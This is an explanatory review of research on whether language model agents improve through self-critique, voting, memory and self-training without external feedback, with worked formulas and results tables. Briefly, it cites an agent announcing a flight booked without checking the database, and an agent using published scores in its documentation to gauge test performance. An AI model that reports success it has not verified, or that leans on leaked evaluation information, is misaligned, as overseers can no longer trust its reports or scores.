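# Whether language model agents improve from their own experience without external feedback

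## What counts as improving without external feedback

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model agent uses such a model to work in steps. It acts through a tool, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, sees the result, and chooses its next action. Since 2023 researchers have built many loops in which an agent reviews its own work. The agent may criticise and rewrite an answer, write down why an attempt failed before trying again, keep notes for later tasks, or produce text for its own further training. Labels, tests and human reviewers cost money, and many tasks have none, so it matters whether these loops still help when nobody tells the agent what it got right. The published evidence is hard to compare, partly because researchers use "self", "feedback" and "improvement" in different senses.

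### The parts of an agent

The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model's information about the current task comes from its context, which is the text it receives at each step, including the instructions, the request, and the record of earlier actions and results. A new session starts with a new context, so whatever the agent worked out in the old one is lost unless it was saved outside the context.

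The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and stored notes. The safety report calls it "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and model together. A score may therefore improve because an engineer changed the harness, even if the model is no better than before.

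Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the whole process into one formula. Let Π stand for the agent, made up of one or more models, their context, their tools and the architecture that connects them. Work on a task produces a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of observations and actions, and some feedback r. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that turns the old agent into a new one:

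Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

The definition allows r to come from the environment or from inside the agent, for example from the model's confidence in its answer. To assess a claim of self-improvement, we need to know where r came from and which part of Π changed.

### Signals, from the inside outwards

A programming task adapted from Anthropic's guide shows how much the source of r matters. A login page lets people in when they leave the password field empty, and the agent has to fix it. Suppose the agent adds a line that rejects any password that is an empty string. The fix is incomplete because a request with no password value at all (a "null") still gets through.

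The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own judgement. The harness prompts the model to reread its patch and look for errors. The model may spot the null case, or it may overlook it again and approve the patch. Revision on this basis is called intrinsic self-correction, because no feedback comes from outside the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) regard it as the more direct test of a model's own abilities, since a gain made with outside help does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

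Agreement among the model's own samples also adds no outside knowledge, though it does use more of what the model can produce. Output varies from run to run, so the harness can request ten patches from scratch and keep the most common solution, a method known as self-consistency. This works well when wrong answers differ from one another and right answers agree. If seven of the ten patches don't handle the null case, the vote favours that bug. Voting is also harder with code, because two correct patches rarely match word for word and the harness needs a way to decide which patches count as the same answer.

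Environment observations are the first signal containing facts that the model did not write. If an agent starts a server and gets an error about an undefined name on line 40, it has useful information. But the server can also start normally when its login page lets anyone in. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent that queries the database has much better evidence than one that trusts its own last message, but it still has to work out for itself whether the reservation is the one the customer wanted.

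An automatic checker gives the agent a standard of correctness set by someone else. For example, a developer may have written a test that sends a request without a password and expects a refusal. If the test fails, the agent finds out that the patch is wrong and which input breaks it. If the agent writes its own tests, the computer still runs them correctly, but the expected results come from the same model that wrote the patch, and a model that omitted the null case from the patch may well omit it from the tests. Error messages can contain either an observation or a checker's result. In the experiments in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), a message held either a crash report, which is the first kind, or an input on which the program's output differed from the expected one, which is the second.

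The last and most external kind of feedback is a verdict or label, such as a security engineer rejecting the patch or a benchmark returning "fail" from tests that the agent cannot see. A verdict may be one word long and far less detailed than a crash report. It still ranks as more external because the ordering is by how much knowledge of what is right comes from outside, and a verdict establishes whether the task as a whole was done correctly. When the label is the true answer to a question and the harness uses it to steer the process, researchers call it an oracle label.

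External feedback means checker results, verdicts and labels. The model's own judgement and agreement among its samples don't count. Observations fall in between, and they are where agents differ most from plain question-answering models. An agent that reads a crash report, for example, gets new evidence that a model can't get by rereading its own essay.

Papers draw the boundary in different places. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, so their definition allows verifiers, reward models and even stronger teacher models. Gao and colleagues discuss majority voting under external rewards, but their table of methods marks the feedback as internal for the three systems they cite for it. Readers therefore have to check the procedure, not just the label, to know what a result shows.

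### Where an improvement can be kept

The agent's experience with the login page can change four things. The first is the current answer, when the agent revises the patch to handle null and nothing else changes. The second is the next attempt at the same task. The agent fails, writes a reflection ("the check must also cover a missing password"), and tries again with that reflection in its context. The third is memory, which is text or code that the agent stores and can read in later tasks, such as building a payment form a month later. The fourth is the agent itself, meaning the model's weights or the code of the harness. Further training on the agent's own transcripts would change the weights, and the agent might edit the harness so that every change to a login page triggers a test with missing values.

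*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the possibilities by physical location instead: the context, the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from a text), an external store, and the weights. This makes their trade-offs easier to see. People can read, correct or delete a stored note, but a note that is still in the store can stop having any effect because newer entries outrank it whenever the harness searches for relevant ones. A lesson in the weights needs no search and may carry over to situations unlike the one it came from, but engineers find it hard to tell how much the change affects or to undo it.

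Improvement on one task is weak evidence of improvement on another. A better second attempt at a login page does not show that the agent will do better on a payment form. Even when an agent learns through memory, doing better on a task it has seen before is different from doing better on a new one. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports the two separately. Task completion rose by 12.3 percentage points on one set of tasks from which the agent had drawn its notes, and by less on tasks it had not used. Only the smaller gains bear on whether the notes help with unfamiliar tasks.

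### How outside information gets in unnoticed

An experiment can supply external feedback even if the agent never sees a label. The simplest case is when the harness uses oracle labels, which give the correct answers, to decide when the agent should stop revising. Suppose a program answers a hundred yes-or-no questions at random. If the harness asks for a revision only when an answer is wrong, and the program switches its answer whenever asked, the final score is 100 per cent. The program only guesses and switches, so all the information about which answers are correct comes from the harness's decision to ask.

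*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some well-known early experiments relied on oracle labels, which show whether an answer is correct. RCI, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and improves its output, stopped revising answers once they were correct, so its results could not include cases where revision made a correct answer wrong. Reflexion, the 2023 method that introduced written reflections between attempts, told the model whether its answer was correct in one of its question-answering experiments. Gao and colleagues nevertheless list Reflexion's feedback as internal. Huang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Stav and colleagues, found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks without oracle labels.

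External feedback can also enter through memory, where it is harder to notice. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each task and a separate module updates the memory from the trajectory "and optionally the reward". Whether the module uses the reward matters because, if it stores only attempts that passed, an entry's presence in memory indicates that the approach worked, even if its text doesn't mention the result. The same thing can happen in training. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own chains of reasoning after discarding those that led to a wrong final answer, which requires correct answers from outside the model.

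Feedback from a test can also enter the prompt through the people who revise it. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, recommends revising the harness in response to test results, and its *Better Harness* calls such tests "training data" for agents. This is sensible engineering, and the company takes steps against overfitting. But if a researcher rewrites the instruction "check your answer" until the score on a benchmark goes up, and then reports that score, some of the benchmark's labels have shaped the instruction.

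Sometimes external feedback reaches an agent through the documents it is given. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) compared ways of using computation on nine tasks. The mean score was 0.90 when the agent made five separate attempts and the best was chosen using validation data, and 0.96 when the agent could keep refining its work for five hours. However, for most tasks the refining agent's documentation included the score other people had reported, and in two of the runs the agent used those figures to estimate how well it was doing on the test. Such details had been removed from the documentation for the separate attempts. The paper acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of computation, and none of the gains over a single attempt was statistically significant.

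### What a fair comparison requires

Kamoi and colleagues argue that "can models correct themselves?" combines three questions, each of which needs its own test and none of which can be answered by an experiment that uses oracle labels. The first is whether a model can improve an answer through its inherent abilities. An experimenter testing this must use the same model for answering and revising, give the revision no information that the first answer lacked, and start from the best first answer the model can produce. The second is whether a model can improve an answer with external information. Here the experimenter may add tools or search results, but must also use them to improve the first answer wherever possible. The third is whether self-correction beats other methods. For this question the starting point doesn't matter, but the final answers must be compared with those of strong alternatives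 that use a similar amount of computation.

Requiring the best possible first answer rules out several reported improvements. Self-Refine, a 2023 method of repeated critique and rewriting, gave the model faulty examples or instructions for some first drafts and proper ones for the revisions. In work on harmful text, researchers often asked for a harmless reply only at the revision stage. RARR searched the web to correct its answers but not to write them. The improvement in these cases may come only from information that the model could have had for its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for running code, arguing that a model cannot easily use an interpreter before it has written a program. This exception is harder to apply to agents that run code from their first step, because they have no clear "first answer".

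An agent that criticises and revises its own work should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation, because each round of revision gives the agent another attempt. If an agent succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, even if it learns nothing. Benefiting from the extra attempts requires some way to recognise the successful one. If tests are available, they can be used to select it for both revision and independent attempts. Without tests, self-consistency is the natural baseline, since it uses the same extra computation and needs no checker.

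In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both methods could use the tests. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing up to twenty independent programs. When it wrote two programs and tried to repair each failure ten times, the ratio was 0.97, slightly worse than starting afresh every time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment's design is still the right one. The result shows that a repair loop can look productive compared with its own first draft, yet gain almost nothing over fresh attempts.

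The answer can also depend on the token budget (a token is a word or part of one). *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to convert the odds of winning into points. Independent sampling gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because a side with ten times as many draws has ten-to-one odds of holding the best one, and those odds correspond to 400 points. Several of the agents improved faster than that at smaller budgets, so continuing to work on a problem was better than starting over. Later their gains fell below that rate, and a fresh session became the better use of additional tokens. A short study and a long one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

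For lessons carried between tasks the matching comparison is a reset control: the same agent on the same tasks, with its memory wiped before each one. Suppose an agent solves 50 of its first hundred tasks and 60 of the next hundred. If the wiped agent also goes from 50 to 60, the later tasks were easier and the memory contributed nothing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the contribution as a difference,

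ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

where P is performance on task t. A positive difference still leaves other explanations open. Notes lengthen the context and may prompt the model to spend more computation, so *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also calls for baselines that receive the full history as plain text, a fixed collection of documents, or the same amount of computation without the memory. The tasks matter too. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, bring back the same puzzles with fresh inputs, so that a stored answer no longer fits, and turn the gap to the reset run into a measure of the share learned.

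A reset control isolates the effect of what the agent retained but doesn't show where that information came from. In *Continual-ARC*, the environment marks every submission correct or incorrect, and the agent decides what to store after seeing the final mark, so an advantage over the reset run is evidence of learning from experience with external feedback. To show learning without external feedback, the experimenter would have to withhold the marks from both the agent and any software that chooses what the agent keeps.

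## How repair and damage rates decide whether revision helps

Revision can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the change in the overall score shows only the difference between the two. In a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems at first and 183 after revising its answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that GPT-4 could have reached these totals by repairing none of its nine mistakes and spoiling eight right answers, or by repairing all nine and spoiling seventeen.

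Researchers need two rates to tell such cases apart. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both for eleven models. It calls the repair rate the "critique score" and reports the share of right answers that survive revision as the "confidence level". Repair figures from different papers may not be comparable, since some papers, such as *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), count repairs as a share of all questions instead of wrong answers.

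### The break-even point

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. After one revision, a(1 − d) of the answers are still right and (1 − a)r have become right, so the new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy rises if repairs outnumber damaged answers, that is, if (1 − a)r is greater than ad. Rearranging gives the condition

a < r/(r + d)

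A model that repairs 30 per cent of its wrong answers and damages 10 per cent of its right ones breaks even when 75 per cent of its initial answers are right. If it starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it repairs 12 and damages 6, and ends with 66. If it starts with 80, it repairs 6 and damages 8, and ends with 78. The rates are the same in both cases, but the higher starting score leaves more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair.

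The more accurate a model already is, the higher the ratio of its repair rate to its damage rate must be for revision to help. Reitich calculates that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75 per cent accuracy and more than 19 times at 95 per cent. A model that starts at 95 per cent and damages more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

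*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured repair and damage rates in open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B, tested on the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, each repaired 35 per cent of their wrong answers. The 70B model damaged only 5 per cent of its right answers, compared with 19 per cent for the 8B model. Yet revision lowered the 70B model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and raised the 8B model's by 25.5. The 70B model had started at 89 per cent accuracy and the 8B model at 17 per cent, so the larger model had far fewer wrong answers to repair and far more right answers to damage.

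The 17 per cent figure looks suspiciously low, because Yang and colleagues recorded 71 per cent on the same benchmark for the closely related Llama 3 8B. They found a gain of only 7 points from revision, so much of the gain in Zhang's test may have made up for a poor first attempt. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang compared.

### Revising again and again

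If the rates stay the same, the new accuracy can go back into the formula for the next round. At r/(r + d) repairs and damage cancel out, so accuracy no longer changes. Call this value a*. Subtracting it from both sides of the formula gives

a′ − a* = (1 − r − d)(a − a*)

Each round of revision multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and a* by 1 − r − d. With a repair rate r of 30 per cent and a damage rate d of 10 per cent, that factor is 0.6 and a* is 75 per cent, so accuracy approaches 75 per cent whether it starts at 60 or 80 per cent.

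Stav and colleagues, whose experiments the next section describes, published the figures needed to work out two contrasting cases. The first is Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The model began with 35 per cent of its answers right. Revision corrected 12.75 per cent of all answers and made 13.25 per cent wrong, so r is 12.75/65, or about 0.20, and d is 13.25/35, or about 0.38. These rates give a limit of 34 per cent. The score would barely change, even though about a quarter of the answers would switch between right and wrong in every round.

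DeepSeek V3.1 did much better on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. One revision repaired about 68 per cent of its wrong answers and damaged about 0.5 per cent of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 78.6 to 92.7 per cent. At the same rates, a second revision would raise it to about 97 per cent and a third to between 98 and 99, approaching a limit near 99. A model can check a SAT solution by putting the values into the formula, which may explain why it damaged so few right answers. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test of 234 formulas, in which case the damage rate comes from a single right answer that the model made wrong. One more would lower the limit to about 98 per cent.

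The table compares these two cases from Stav and colleagues with the two Llama models from Zhang's study. The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming constant rates.

| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after one revision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% | 99% |
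| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |

If the harness uses oracle labels to stop the model from revising right answers, the damage rate d is zero and the limit is 100 per cent for any repair rate above zero. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195 with this setup. Reitich can infer that the model repaired exactly four answers, because it could not change any that were already right.

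### Why the rates do not stay constant

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it with eight models on eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The measured accuracy closely matched the predictions. Their procedure made constant rates more likely, because the model received only its latest answer in each round, whereas an agent usually works with a growing record of its attempts.

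Even in that procedure, constant rates are a reasonable assumption for one question but not for a whole test, because some mistakes are slips that the model fixes when it rechecks its answer and others come from a misunderstanding that it repeats. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, 25 through slips that it always repairs and 25 through misunderstandings that it never repairs, and it never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The repair rate in the first round is 50 per cent, so the formula predicts 75 right answers after one round, 87.5 after two, and eventually 100. The real total stays at 75, because only misunderstandings remain after the first round.

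*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model stopped making progress after one round, having corrected 20 per cent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round and corrected 68 and 61 per cent of theirs. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. The paper attributes the difference in correction to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" mistakes. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also found that when GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repaired computer programs, their recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

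The wording of the request also changes the rates. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama 3 8B. On BoolQ, asking the question again led to a repair rate of 30 per cent and a damage rate of 14 per cent. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these to 9 and 4 per cent, and one that told the model to look for errors raised them to 62 and 45 per cent. The accuracy limits for the three prompts are about 68, 70 and 58 per cent, respectively. The confidence prompt has the highest limit, but accuracy approaches it so slowly that plain re-asking is still ahead after one round. With the error-seeking prompt, r + d is greater than 1, so the model was more likely to end up right if its first answer had been wrong. Over repeated rounds, accuracy would overshoot the limit and swing back.

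Repair and damage rates from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, showing one model a second model's worked solution before the first model answered. Predictions based on a single pair of rates were off by an average of 7 percentage points when the test contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to about 4 points. Extra material in the prompt can also raise the damage rate. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. It broke 100 when the prompt included material that another model, Mistral, had written to help.

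### Choosing which answers to keep

A model can also judge its answers and keep only the ones it accepts. Let T be the share of right answers that it accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The accepted answers then consist of aT right ones and (1 − a)F wrong ones, so the accuracy among them is

aT/(aT + (1 − a)F)

The share of accepted answers that are right is higher than the model's accuracy, a, only if the model accepts a larger share of its right answers, T, than of its wrong ones, F. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, 73 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 95 per cent of both, the share stays at 60 per cent, however thorough its written reviews look.

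Suppose the model replaces each rejected answer with a fresh attempt, which has the usual chance a of being right. Accuracy over all the questions then rises by a(1 − a)(T − F), or 9.6 percentage points in the example. Real gains will probably be smaller, because a model tends to reject answers to hard questions, where the new attempt is also likely to fail. Rewriting a rejected answer adds a second source of error. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent's checker and repairer are both unreliable, repair can damage plans that were already correct.

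A low damage rate can reflect the order in which answers are listed rather than good judgement. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 maths problems and had another model, Qwen 2.5, choose one. With the original answer listed first, Qwen chose it 79 per cent of the time. After Reitich shuffled the order, Qwen still chose whichever answer came first 67.5 per cent of the time. On problems where the answers differed but none was better than the original, shuffling cut accuracy from 72 to 59 per cent, so Qwen had kept some right answers because they were listed first. On the 28 problems where the original was wrong and an alternative was right, shuffling raised accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent.

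Zhang tried a different kind of selection, using a small classifier to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81 to 72 per cent, while using the classifier raised it to 86. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent, but with the classifier it stayed at 56. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. They also depend on external feedback, since the classifier was trained on labelled examples.

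### What voting amplifies

Self-consistency chooses the answer that appears most often across samples, so taking more samples makes it more likely to choose the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose a single sample gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and one of many other answers otherwise. A vote among 100 samples picks the right answer only about 28 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 about 3 per cent. If the right answer came up 40 per cent of the time and the wrong one 35, the vote among 1,000 would be right about 97 per cent of the time. With enough samples, accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of questions for which the right answer is the most common.

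Average accuracy can rise despite many losses of this kind. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the problems for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because voting made a right answer much more likely on a few problems.

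Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights and collected about 75,000 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Agreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right. The practical harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

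A method that overrides the majority vote among sampled answers can also repair wrong answers or damage correct ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these changes "rescues" and "regressions", and found that similar gains in accuracy on programming tasks came with different numbers of regressions. To rescue an answer, the method must either find a correct alternative among the samples or produce one itself.

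### The generation-verification gap

Finding a right answer among several may be easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. A model produces many answers and scores each of them. The experimenter then gives more weight to those with higher scores, for instance by discarding everything below a threshold. If J(f) is the average true quality of model f's answers and f_w stands for the same answers after weighting, the gap is

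gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

For a single question and a simple accept-or-reject filter, the gap equals the accuracy among the accepted answers minus a, and is positive exactly when T exceeds F. The model can filter without labels, although the experimenter needs them to measure the gap.

Song and colleagues identify what a model needs to improve by training on answers it has filtered itself. Its answers must vary in quality, its scores must help separate good answers from bad, and the trained model must reproduce the distribution of filtered answers. They tested models from 2024 and earlier on maths problems, with 128 answers to each question, and measured how much filtering raised accuracy. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, filtering gave no gain or lowered accuracy with nearly every scoring method, even though these models solved some of the problems. Medium and large models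 gained from filtering when they reasoned before scoring. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gain also grew with the computation used in the model's original training.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. Based on the selection formula, this may be partly because a filter that always gives the same result for the same text removes nothing the second time, since the remaining errors are the ones it accepts.

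Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling-off with two equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers (the "solver") and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects after scoring them (the "verifier"). Lower values stand for greater ability. During training,

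dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

where E is a driving force that grows with the gap G = U_s − U_v. The model assumes that the solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is greater than β, and that E is roughly kG − b. The gap then shrinks in proportion to e^(−k(α − β)t) until it reaches b/k, and both abilities level off. If the gap is G₀ at the start, the total fall in U_s is α(G₀ − b/k)/(α − β), so a larger initial gap allows more improvement.

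In training runs with Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the relation between the gap and its rate of change was nearly linear, as the theory assumes. Other models' learning curves were also close to exponential. The equations summarise the course of training, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to derive them from how a neural network works. One weakness of their measure is that uncertainty also falls when a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

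### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain could come from sharpening, which shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest by some measure of its own, called the self-reward. In the simplest version, the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. They suggest that sharpening could help because good responses often have a high probability but are hard to find.

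A model may miss its own most probable response. Suppose the first word is A with probability 60 per cent and B with probability 40 per cent. A has six equally likely continuations, so each full response starting with A has a probability of 10 per cent. The single response starting with B has a probability of 40 per cent, but a program that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and misses it. Searching all possible responses can take an impractical amount of computation, but the model can easily calculate the probability of any response it already has.

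Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often worked better than always choosing the most likely next word. Training some of the models on the selected responses also improved their answers without repeated sampling. The theory requires "coverage", meaning that the original model must already give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. A training method that deliberately explores unusual responses can relax this requirement.

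The theory shows when a model can learn to produce responses with a high self-reward, but whether those responses are right depends on the task. Voting is a form of sharpening in which the self-reward is an answer's frequency, and researchers also use majority votes as a training reward. In the example with 35 and 40 per cent, voting sharpens the model towards the mistake. An answer's probability can also mislead. Althoubi found a case in which, with the same weights, a more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

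### Whether a closed loop can add information

A common objection is that a model can't learn anything from itself, because its output contains only what was already in its weights and its prompt. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let W be some fact about the world, X everything the model has at the start, and Y anything it computes from X, with or without random sampling. Then

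I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No number of critiques, votes or rounds of training on its own output can give the model more information about the world than it had at the start. If nothing in the weights or the prompt bears on whether a customer has a flight reservation, further thought will not settle it.

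The inequality does not account for the computation needed to use information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so the factors add no information in the technical sense. But a model that gets them wrong can multiply its answer out, notice that the product doesn't match, and try again. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that found new ideas in chess by playing against itself, even though those ideas were not new information as the inequality measures it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that can access only three of five facts at first. Reasoning with limited computation brings out the other two, whereas with unlimited computation all five would have been available from the start and reasoning would add nothing.

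*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement but accepts that more computation can improve access to what the inputs contain. Its objection therefore rules out new knowledge of the world, but not better answers. Revision doesn't guarantee better answers, though, because it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

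The theorem applies only while the agent receives no new information from outside. Looking up the reservation in the airline's database adds such information, so the original ceiling no longer holds. Running a self-contained program adds no facts about the outside world, because the code and its input already determine the result. It can still raise the repair rate, because the interpreter does a calculation that the model might get wrong.

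## Asking a model to revise its own answer

The simplest loop gives a model its own answer and asks for a better one. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general method and reported large gains on six of seven tasks. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that similar loops lowered scores on maths and general knowledge questions. The two results are compatible because the tasks, first prompts and measures of success all differed.

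### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts. The first asks for a draft. The second contains the task and the draft and asks for feedback. The third asks for a revision, and includes every earlier draft with its feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. If M is the model, x the task, yₜ the draft after t revisions and fₜ the feedback on it, the steps are

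y₀ = M(p₁, x)

fₜ = M(p₂, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p₃, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prompts. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. It normally returns the last draft. Acronyms were an exception, because a revision could make one easier to spell but harder to pronounce, so the loop returned the version that the model had scored highest.

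Each prompt also contains a few worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt show the model how to identify a specific fault and suggest a fix. When a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model wrote that the code was slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and then rewrote the program to use it.

The table gives the scores before and after refinement for three OpenAI models of the time.

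| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the opinion in a review | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, % | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
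| Making code faster | Programs improved, % | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given words | Words included, % | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School maths | Problems solved, % | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues summarise these results as an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the average mixes different kinds of measurement. In the conversation task, the two figures for each model add up to 100, so they are the shares of votes for the first draft and the revision. GPT-4's gain of 49 points there means that the revision won about three comparisons in four, whereas the same gain in maths would mean that the model solved 49 more problems in every 100.

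It also matters who judged the outputs. For the three preference tasks, the researchers compared 150 pairs of outputs per task themselves, without knowing which method had produced each output, and used GPT-4 as a second judge. They preferred the revised review in 75 per cent of cases and the original in 21. For acronyms, they preferred the revision in 45 per cent of cases and the original in 12, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 alone judged how well the variables in a program were named.

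Some of the improvement came from rewriting rather than from the feedback. GPT-3.5's acronym score rose from 41.6 to 48.0 when the model redrafted without feedback, to 54.0 with generic feedback and to 56.4 with specific feedback. But on the opinion-reversal task, ChatGPT scored zero without feedback and 43.2 with it. Most of the gains came in the first round. In the task with 20 to 30 given words, the average score across the three models rose from 29 to 40 after one revision, then to 47 after the second and 50 after the third.

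Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the loop helped only by giving the model extra attempts. They had ChatGPT write four independent outputs, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. This is better evidence than a comparison with a single draft, but four rounds of feedback and revision can take nine calls to the model, compared with four for the independent drafts.

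### Why mathematics barely moved

On the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94 per cent of the time, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections had been to wrong answers, it would have approved about three quarters of its mistakes. One wrong operation can go unnoticed in a solution that reads smoothly, whereas a missing word or a dull reply is easy to see.

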